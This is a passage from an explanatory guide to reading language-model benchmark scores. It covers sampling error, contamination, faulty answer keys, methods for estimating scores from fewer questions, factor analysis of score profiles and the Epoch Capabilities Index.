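Even a perfectly documented score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that comes from having drawn these questions and not others like them. For a percentage, it is

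√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A model that gets 80% of 200 items right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the score is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. Testers who calculate intervals this way will capture the true figure about 95% of the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

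The true figure here is the model's accuracy on a large pool of similar questions, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls generalized accuracy. Running the same 200 items again averages out the model's inconsistency, but it can't correct for an unlucky selection of questions. The interval also doesn't account for any of the differences in setup described above.

Suppose a radar chart shows ten such scores, each from 200 different items. If the model's true accuracy is 80% on all ten benchmarks, the chart should be a regular shape. But the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about 9 points by chance, so the model will seem to have a clear strength and a clear weakness. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true figure. If the chart leaves out the intervals, readers may try to explain differences that aren't real. Comparing two models'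 charts adds the second model's errors.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model saw test items during training, so it may remember answers it couldn't have worked out. Old public benchmarks are most exposed because copies of their questions and answers are all over the internet. A benchmark published after the model's training is safe from this, so one profile can contain both inflated and clean scores.

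Contamination inflates scores most where the model is weakest. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items on each of two benchmarks, a score that would have been 60% rises to 68%, while one that would have been 90% rises only to 92%. Contamination can therefore hide weaknesses that a profile should reveal.

There are several ways to detect contamination, all imperfect. Developers can search their training data for the test items, but a search for exact matches misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Outsiders can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence of contamination, but a contaminated model can still fail this test. Outsiders can also write new questions of the same kind and look for a drop in score, though a drop might only mean that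 the new questions are harder.

Agents with web access can have a similar advantage even if their training data wasn't contaminated. Epoch AI warns that they may find the original test data online, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

Fresh or private items prevent a model from recalling published answers. NIST has started a programme to test models on blind data, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes as an attempt to assess models more objectively than public benchmarks do. But fresh items lose this protection once they are public, and some people may have access to private ones. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. Testing a model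 through a vendor's online service also sends the questions to that vendor. Even private items don't remove the advantage of a model trained heavily on the same kind of task.

### Wrong answer keys

Another drawback of private items is that few outsiders can check the answers. Epoch AI originally had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and reported errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final error rates for the first version were 43% for Tiers 1 to 3, as mentioned earlier, and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the second version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

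When a model has scores only on the first version, Epoch AI rescales them so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. The highest possible score in Tiers 1 to 3 was 57%, so a score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%. Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, 55% becomes (55 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 40%.

The correction for errors assumes that a model scores zero on a faulty problem. If a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the answer key, its rescaled score will be too high. Rescaling also magnifies the sampling error, in this case by a factor of 1.75. Rescaling can't change the order of models on that benchmark, but it does change how the benchmark compares with the others in a profile.

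Benchmarks outside mathematics also contain faulty items. The vendor LayerLens reports in *What a benchmark score actually measures* that human reviewers for OpenAI judged 249 of 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. A buyer can look for faults by checking the items where most models disagree with the answer key, but disagreement doesn't prove that an item is faulty. When Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker on 998 such questions, it confirmed an error in only 238.

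### What to record, and when to rerun

These details should accompany each score:

- the exact model version, the host and the date
- the benchmark version, the number of items and any that the tester left out
- the prompt, the extraction rule and the grading model, if there is one
- the reasoning effort, temperature and response limit, and the share of responses that reached the limit
- the tools, agent software and computing resources
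- who ran the test, how many times, and the standard error

Copying a score is reasonable when one evaluator has tested every shortlisted model in the same way, with settings close to the buyer's own. If the scores come from different evaluators, a sensible rule is to treat a gap of less than 5 points on a question-and-answer benchmark, or less than 15 on an agentic one, as inconclusive. Changing the software commonly shifts scores by about this much, and in extreme cases by much more. If the choice depends on an inconclusive gap, the buyer should rerun the benchmark.

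The rerun has to include every model still in contention, because a new score isn't comparable with the old copied ones. The buyer should start with a model that already has a well-documented score. If the new score differs from the documented one by much more than sampling error, the buyer should look for a fault in the setup before paying to test the rest.

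## Testing with fewer questions

Rerunning a large benchmark on every shortlisted model can be expensive. The simplest way to reduce the cost is to ask each model a random sample of the questions and report the percentage it gets right. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's score on 100 random ones differed from its full score by an average of 3.45 points. Most other methods use earlier models' results to reduce this error. They require a record of which questions each earlier model got right, so a leaderboard that gives only total scores isn't enough.

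### Item response theory

A question that every model gets right is no help in telling them apart. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the design of exams for people, puts a number on how much each question helps. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's *ability*, and b is the item's *difficulty*, on the same scale. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The scale has no natural units, so researchers usually set the average ability to about 0, with most models between −2 and 2.

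If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination is 2, the chances become 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two models better. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is always 50%. This matches Zhou and colleagues' definition of ability, but their difficulties come from ratings of the questions. In IRT, a program estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination from a table of which earlier models got which items right.

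The *Fisher information* of an item measures how much the answer narrows down the model's ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give it as a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when the model has a 50% chance. These are the values for a model with an ability of 1, on items with a discrimination of 1:

| Difficulty of the item | Chance of success | Information |
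|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.197 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.045 |

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen items of difficulty 1 have a total information of 4, so the standard error is 0.5. The same precision would take 89 items of difficulty −2.

### Adaptive testing

The best items for a model depend on its ability, which the tester doesn't know at the start. An adaptive test solves this by estimating the ability as it goes. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses this procedure:

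1. Ask a randomly chosen question.
2. Estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
3. Ask the unused question with the most information at that ability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error is small enough, or until the model has answered a set number of questions.

The test soon matches the difficulty of its questions to the model's ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that the test skips questions the model would almost certainly get right or wrong.

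Since the models answer different questions, their raw percentages aren't comparable. The tester has to compare their estimated abilities, which are only as accurate as the estimates of question difficulty. The standard error can also be too small. *Enough is enough*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the information from different questions can be added up only if ability is the sole reason their results are correlated. Real benchmarks contain groups of similar questions, so each extra one adds less information than the formula suggests, and an adaptive test may stop too early.

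### Choosing a fixed set of questions

A fixed set is simpler, because every model answers the same questions and can answer them all at once. Vivek and colleagues introduced an early method, Anchor Points, in 2024. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), the tester groups questions that the same earlier models got right, then asks the new model only the most typical question from each group. Each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. If 100 questions form groups of 50, 30 and 20, and the new model gets the first and last of the three typical questions right, its estimated score is 70%.

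Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) added IRT in *tinyBenchmarks*. Their method groups questions by their estimated difficulty and discrimination. It estimates the new model's ability from its answers to the typical questions, then uses the IRT formula to predict its chance of answering each of the others correctly. The final estimate combines these predictions with the weighted score from Anchor Points. *tinyBenchmarks* reports an average error of under 2 points with 100 MMLU questions.

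Metabench (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of abilities into bands and keeps the most informative question for each. It shortened the six benchmarks of the original Open LLM Leaderboard to less than 3% of their combined length. But the method used results from more than 5,000 models, which Bean, Seedat and colleagues consider impractical in most cases (*Scales++*, 2025).

DISCO keeps the questions on which earlier models disagree most. For each question, it compares the probabilities that the earlier models gave to each answer option, and it selects the 100 questions where these differ most. It then runs the new model on those questions and records its probabilities too. A predictor fitted to the earlier models turns this record into an estimate of the full score. Rubinstein and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found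 these average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Questions asked | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 100 | 3.45 | 2.61 |
| tinyBenchmarks, best version | 100 | 2.08 | 2.18 |
| metabench | 150 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Random questions, DISCO's predictor | 100 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| DISCO | 100 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

More than two-thirds of DISCO's improvement on MMLU came from the predictor, and the rest came from how it chose questions. Similarly, Bowyer and colleagues made the older methods more accurate by keeping their questions and replacing only the prediction step. They used a better regression, a formula that gives each answer a weight learned from earlier models.

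DISCO needs the model's probability for each of several fixed answers, so it doesn't suit translation or summarising, or online services that don't provide probabilities. It also needs many earlier models. With 382 earlier models, its ranking of the new models on MMLU had a correlation of 0.987 with the true ranking. With 30, the correlation fell to 0.844, below the 0.916 from averaging scores on 100 random questions.

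### Counting the cost of each question

Questions also differ in cost. Krumdick and colleagues found that a BIG-Bench Extra Hard question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. They therefore divided each question's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use, and picked the questions with the highest ratios.

They tested this on 65 models and 163 tasks, using an adaptive test that estimates several abilities per model instead of one. They predicted a new model's scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered no questions, which is harder than estimating the rest of a benchmark. Taking each question's token use into account during selection reduced the tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens,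 regardless of how informative they were, didn't work well. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose token use depends heavily on the effort setting, so the saving for them is less certain.

### Starting without earlier results

A new or private benchmark has no earlier results to learn from, so Scales++ chooses questions by what they require. GPT-4o rates every question on 16 of the scales that Zhou and colleagues developed, such as logical reasoning. The method groups questions with similar ratings and asks the new model a typical one from each group. It then combines the model's weighted score on these questions with a second estimate, based on how the model's success varies with the ratings.

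Bean and colleagues report that Scales++ takes 18 times less work to set up, because it needs 16 ratings per question instead of answers from about 300 earlier models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, they report an average error of 2.9 points using 2% of the questions, against 3.2 for a random 2%. The test included only six models, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Scales++ had a clearer advantage with 1% of the questions, with an error of 3.5 points against 5.3 for random selection. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, its error was 3.2 points with about 70 questions, against 4.2 for random selection. With 2% of the questions, both had an error of 1.4 points.

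The set-up may still cost more than it saves. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, Scales++ needs 16,000 ratings, while running five models on the whole benchmark takes 5,000 answers. If a rating costs as much as an answer, as Bean and colleagues assume, the method lowers the total cost only for someone testing at least 17 models. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small neural network that rated 28,659 questions in under 20 minutes, and its errors were similar to those of Scales++.

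### When the new model is stronger

In the comparison they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could ask a new model only 50 questions. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they fitted them to the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. These are the average errors in percentage points:

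| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso, a regression that picks its own questions | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Optimising questions and weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Filling in missing results from the main patterns (PCA) | 3.7 | 14.9 |
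| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT only | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, using regression to predict the full score from a random sample of questions did better than almost every other method. On average across the benchmarks, its error was 37% lower than that of the plain average, and trying 10,000 different samples improved the predictions only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the questions matters much less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

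The same regression was off by 13.6 points on stronger models, about three times the error of the plain average. Increasing the number of questions to 200 only reduced the regression's error to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

The regression fails because it learns its weights from weaker models. If they all failed a question, their results on it don't vary, so the regression gives it no weight and a new model gets no credit for solving it. A strong model may also get nearly all the other questions right, and the regression has no earlier model with similar results from which to estimate its score on the full test. This type of regression also pulls predictions towards the earlier models' average. Bowyer and colleagues saw the effect in their own method, which tended to predict too low a score for the best models. They advise against using it on models much better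 or much worse than the earlier ones.

Besides a new model's strength, its similarity to earlier models also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each new model succeeded and failed on the same questions as the earlier ones, beyond what their overall scores would produce by chance. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error tended to be larger when this similarity was low.

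Rubinstein and colleagues regard splitting models by performance as an artificial stress test. They fitted DISCO to models released before 13 January 2024 and tested it on later ones. DISCO ranked the later models as well as it ranked models in a random split, but the later models weren't necessarily stronger. All the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where, according to Krumdick and colleagues, most entries are adaptations of a few base models, so the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones. Someone testing a new frontier model should give more weight to Zhang and colleagues' results.

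### Correcting the prediction

The only method that beat the plain average on stronger models was the corrected estimator, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with a random sample of questions. A regression then uses the earlier models' results on each question to predict whether the new model will get it right. The estimate is

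sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the unasked questions − average prediction for the asked questions),

where n is the number of questions asked and N is the number in the benchmark.

Suppose the new model is asked 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and gets 70% of them right. The predictions are far too low, averaging 50% for the questions asked and 45% for the rest. Filling in the missing answers with those predictions would give a score of 47.5%. The corrected estimate is 70 + 0.9 × (45 − 50) = 65.5%. Most of the error cancels out because the predictions are too low for both groups of questions, but the estimate still accounts for the unasked questions looking slightly harder.

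The corrected estimator is more accurate than the plain average when the predictions are good, and about as accurate when they are bad. On stronger models, it cut the error by 12.6% with 50 questions and by 2.3% with 200.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to predictions from a different method, matrix completion, which fills in a table of models and questions by finding patterns in the known results. To measure prediction error fairly, it hides some of the new model's known results, predicts them from the rest, and repeats this until it has predicted every one. It also calculates an interval around the final score. With a large enough sample, this interval is valid even if the predictions are poor.

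On five benchmarks, including MMLU, translation and SWE-bench, CollabEval made the intervals over 20% narrower on average when the sample was small. Where the plain average needed 60% of the questions, CollabEval reached the same precision with about 45%. This saves a quarter of the questions, far less than the 99% that DISCO reports, but CollabEval also gives a reliable measure of the uncertainty. It still helped when all the earlier models were weak, though less than when they were a random mixture. On three of the five benchmarks, however, Fisch and colleagues treated existing systems in turn as the new model, so the new model wasn't always stronger than the rest.

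### Telling close models apart

A small average error can still be too large for choosing between two good models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a shortened benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the full one. They called a method consistent if the orders matched at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method was consistent for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, more than half of the comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters did not meet the 80% standard.

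Ranking fairly close models often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised methods. For models only 2 points apart, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time with 10 questions, but several, including random selection, passed 90% with 500.

Asking every model the same questions also helps, because an unusually easy sample then raises all their scores. Fisch and colleagues found that using the same questions made the estimated difference between two new models more precise, with or without CollabEval.

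### Which method to use

If the new model is similar to earlier ones, as when a company compares several adaptations of one open model, a random sample of questions plus regression is a good choice. Bowyer and colleagues got good results with about 30 earlier models, but they needed each model's answers to every benchmark question. The tester can check the method by leaving a few of the earlier models out of the regression and predicting their scores. If the prediction for the new model differs from its score on the sample by much more than sampling error, the new model probably isn't similar enough to the earlier ones, and the sample score is safer to use.

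For a new frontier model, the tester should use a random sample and report either the plain average or a corrected estimate, with an interval. The correction is worthwhile if the earlier results are already available. Otherwise, the money is better spent on more questions. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the random sample beats every method, even among similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For similar models, the average error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.9 points with 50 questions and regression.

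With no earlier results, random selection is again the best starting point, and Scales++ is worth considering if many models will take the same benchmark and each can answer only a few dozen questions. Sometimes earlier models each answered different questions, so the results are partial. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes using their stored answers by comparing the content of the responses as well as the scores. Short benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 are best run in full, because leaving out tasks would make their scores even less precise.

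## Reducing many scores to a few abilities

A model tested on forty benchmarks has forty scores, but many of them may carry much the same information. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) and *factor analysis* reduce these scores to a few numbers by finding benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together across models. Researchers often interpret these numbers as the model's underlying abilities, but that interpretation is harder to justify than the calculation itself.

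### A worked example

This invented score matrix has the same four benchmarks as the first example, but five new models:

| Model | Reading long documents | Translation | Arithmetic | Fixing code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 39 | 31 | 49 | 41 | 40 |
| W | 58 | 62 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| X | 56 | 64 | 56 | 64 | 60 |
| Y | 58 | 62 | 78 | 82 | 70 |
| Z | 89 | 81 | 79 | 71 | 80 |

Reading and translation scores have a correlation of 0.91, and so do arithmetic and code scores. Correlations between a task in one pair and a task in the other are lower, at 0.53 to 0.62.

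PCA first finds the weighted sum of the four benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance. In this table, the best weights are all equal, so the first component amounts to the plain average, which accounts for 77% of the variance. PCA then finds the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the average, that accounts for the most remaining variance. Here, this second component is the difference between a model's two language scores and its two technical scores, and it accounts for another 19%.

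Two numbers can therefore nearly replace the four scores. Model Y has an average of 70 and does 20 points better on technical tasks than on language tasks. From that alone, we would predict 60 on both language tasks and 80 on both technical tasks. The actual scores are 58 and 62 on the language tasks and 78 and 82 on the technical tasks.

A benchmark's *loading* on a component shows how strongly the two are related. In this example, it is the correlation between them. Every benchmark has a loading of 0.88 on the average. On the difference, reading and translation have loadings of 0.44, and arithmetic and code have loadings of −0.44. Squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the component accounts for, so the average accounts for 77% of each benchmark's variance.

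Factor analysis produces a similar table of loadings, but it starts from an assumption about where scores come from:

score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + … + a part specific to the benchmark

The factors are latent, meaning they are inferred from the correlations rather than observed directly. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer factor analysis to PCA because it separates out the variation in scores that is specific to each benchmark. PCA mixes that variation into its components, so one benchmark with unusual scores can dominate a component.

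### Why factors have no names

Both methods return only numbers, so a person has to look at which benchmarks have high loadings and guess what those benchmarks have in common. We might call the difference in the example "language versus technical skill", but the same numbers could appear if some developers had trained their models on more code than others.

We could also describe each model in the table by a language score and a technical score instead of an average and a difference. For model Y, these scores would be 60 and 80. We can calculate either pair of numbers from the other, so the data can't show which pair is the real one. But the first description includes a general ability, while the second has two separate abilities with a correlation of 0.6. Statisticians call this kind of switch a *rotation*. When one paper finds a general ability and another finds several distinct ones, they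 may be describing similar data in different ways.

### Three factors, eight or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Each factor accounts for between 17% and 33% of the variance, and together they account for 82%. These are some of the loadings:

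| Task | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (XSUM) | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| HellaSwag | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Predicting the text of tweets (TwitterAAE) | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |
| Spotting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 |

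(Loadings can exceed 1 here because the method allows the factors to be correlated.) The factor names fit some tasks better than others. Before the analysis, one of the researchers labelled each task with the main ability it tests, putting TruthfulQA under knowledge and the toxic comments task under comprehension, but both ended up in the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that naming factors is partly subjective.

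The sample was also small, at 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical measures. A second method, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors, but it used the same models. The reasoning factor depends mostly on two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above about 1. These two account for more than three-quarters of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor could reflect almost any difference between them and the other models in 2022.

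With many more models, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor. They used 591 models and 12 tests, and every test had a positive correlation with every other, averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. (A higher figure of 85%, which other papers cite, comes from an earlier analysis by Ilić.)

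A single general factor didn't fit the scores well by itself. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, and they concede that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

Other studies also find a dominant first dimension, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies PCA to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two components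 to predict missing scores in their matrix of public results.

Maimon and colleagues reduced the scores of 60 models on a broader set of 44 tasks to eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose eight partly by requiring the factors to account for 85% of the variance, and they don't claim it is the only correct number.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a general component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, with a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The next component had positive weights on agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld and negative weights on benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from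 OpenAI. This component was only just distinguishable from noise, and the calculation used estimates for many missing scores, but it matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agents and coding.

These results conflict less than the different numbers of factors suggest. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found have correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with each other, and the average correlation between the 27 tasks is 0.56. One general ability and some smaller differences could probably describe the same data. Across the studies, models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The number of further dimensions worth keeping varies between studies, depending on the tasks, the models and the researchers' rule for when to stop adding dimensions.

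### Old models and new models

Epoch AI has measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with Epoch's general index and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that correlation is automatic because the index combines all the benchmarks.

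Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models each benchmark covers. Results on Time Horizons, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

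A buyer's shortlist usually resembles the second case, so scores on one benchmark are likely to predict scores on another less well than a correlation of 0.73 implies. A general factor is also likely to account for less of the variance within a shortlist, since much of its share may come from the difference between old models and new ones.

### What the general factor measures

Much of the general factor reflects how much computing went into training a model. Ruan and colleagues compared models within families, in which a developer uses a similar recipe at different sizes. In each family, every tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount to the first component. A straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variance, although some families, such as Llama-2, had only three sizes, and a line often fits three points well. The amount added ranged from 0.13 for OPT to 0.58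 for CodeLlama, so the same increase in computing raised benchmark scores far more with some recipes than with others.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities identified in earlier studies are often proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, and Ruan and colleagues' approach leaves out measurement error.

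Kearns tested this on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Separating out size removed the dominant factor and fit the data better, given the statistical model's complexity, than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach, but those tests were other parts of BIG-Bench Hard, which are easier to predict than an unrelated benchmark.

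Model size can't fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor's correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.54, so a linear fit to size would account for 29% of its variance. Correcting for size also helps little when choosing among leading commercial models, because their developers rarely publish the number of parameters.

### Differences in practice

Training on particular kinds of task may explain much of how models differ, even if size and computing explain much of what they have in common. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). It differs from contamination because the model hasn't seen the test questions, only others like them. They don't regard it as cheating, but it can make one family of models look better than another only because the first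 was trained more on similar questions.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked whether 24 benchmarks rank models in the same order when every model has had the same practice. They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and, before each test, trained each model further on that benchmark's own practice questions, which produced 1,464 adapted models.

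They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs, on average, to about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, the set of short factual questions, had been an outlier, and its average rose from 0.23 to 0.74. After the extra training, the first component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores across all the models, and 93% within a single family.

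*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect without a separate set of practice questions. Models were trained on one example from a benchmark, then on the remaining questions without the answers. Afterwards, the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models much more consistently.

This is good evidence that many of the strengths and weaknesses in a profile come from practice. They still matter to a buyer who will use the model as it is, since a model without practice at a task will do it badly. But a buyer who plans to train an open model on their own examples should care more about the model's general level, because the training may remove much of its weakness on that task. The evidence covers only fairly small models and mostly multiple-choice questions.

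### Do models have one main ability?

Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents and coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

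The train-before-test results point somewhat the other way. Equal training brought the models' rankings on language, medicine and mathematics much closer together, which would be surprising if abilities were entirely separate. But bigger models might learn more from any kind of training, which would produce the same result without a single ability for solving every problem. The evidence therefore supports a strong general tendency but doesn't establish its cause.

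The ADeLe Team object to discovering abilities from correlations. They argue that factor analysis works fairly well for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests. AI has neither advantage, since new models arrive constantly and the benchmarks cover only some kinds of task. They point out that Burnham's data consisted mostly of reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

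They also point out that an ability can't appear as a factor if all the models have it, or if none do. Suppose all five models in the example scored 95% on a spelling test. The scores wouldn't vary, so spelling wouldn't appear as a factor, even though a proofreading job depends on it. Adding a model that was bad at spelling might then produce a new factor, even though the other five hadn't changed. For these reasons the ADeLe Team prefer scales defined in advance, which don't depend on the models being compared.

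One reply is that a factor can predict well without being a real ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height predicts reading skill well because both increase with age, even though being tall doesn't help a child read. Maimon and colleagues take a similar position, using "skill" only to describe a pattern in the scores. Ruan and colleagues used components from simple benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, without needing to settle what the components were.

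The height example also shows the limits of this reply. Among children in the same school year, height barely predicts who reads well. Similarly, a general factor may predict well across several generations of models but poorly among the similar models on a shortlist.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put models on one general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This approach applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's capability replaces ability, a benchmark's slope replaces discrimination, and the formula gives the model's expected score on the benchmark. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the score matrix, and sets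 the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models near its difficulty level, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of ECI scores.

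Because the difficulties are on the same scale as the capabilities, the index can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It can also compare an early model with a current one, even if all the early model's benchmarks are now saturated. To limit noise, Epoch AI requires each model to have four scores between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing. It also publishes a 90% interval for each model.

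Epoch AI explains that a model's ECI may shift slightly when new models or benchmarks enter the data, even if its own scores haven't changed. A highly specialised model may also get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. The ADeLe Team consider the scale unstable for the first reason and too narrow for the second.

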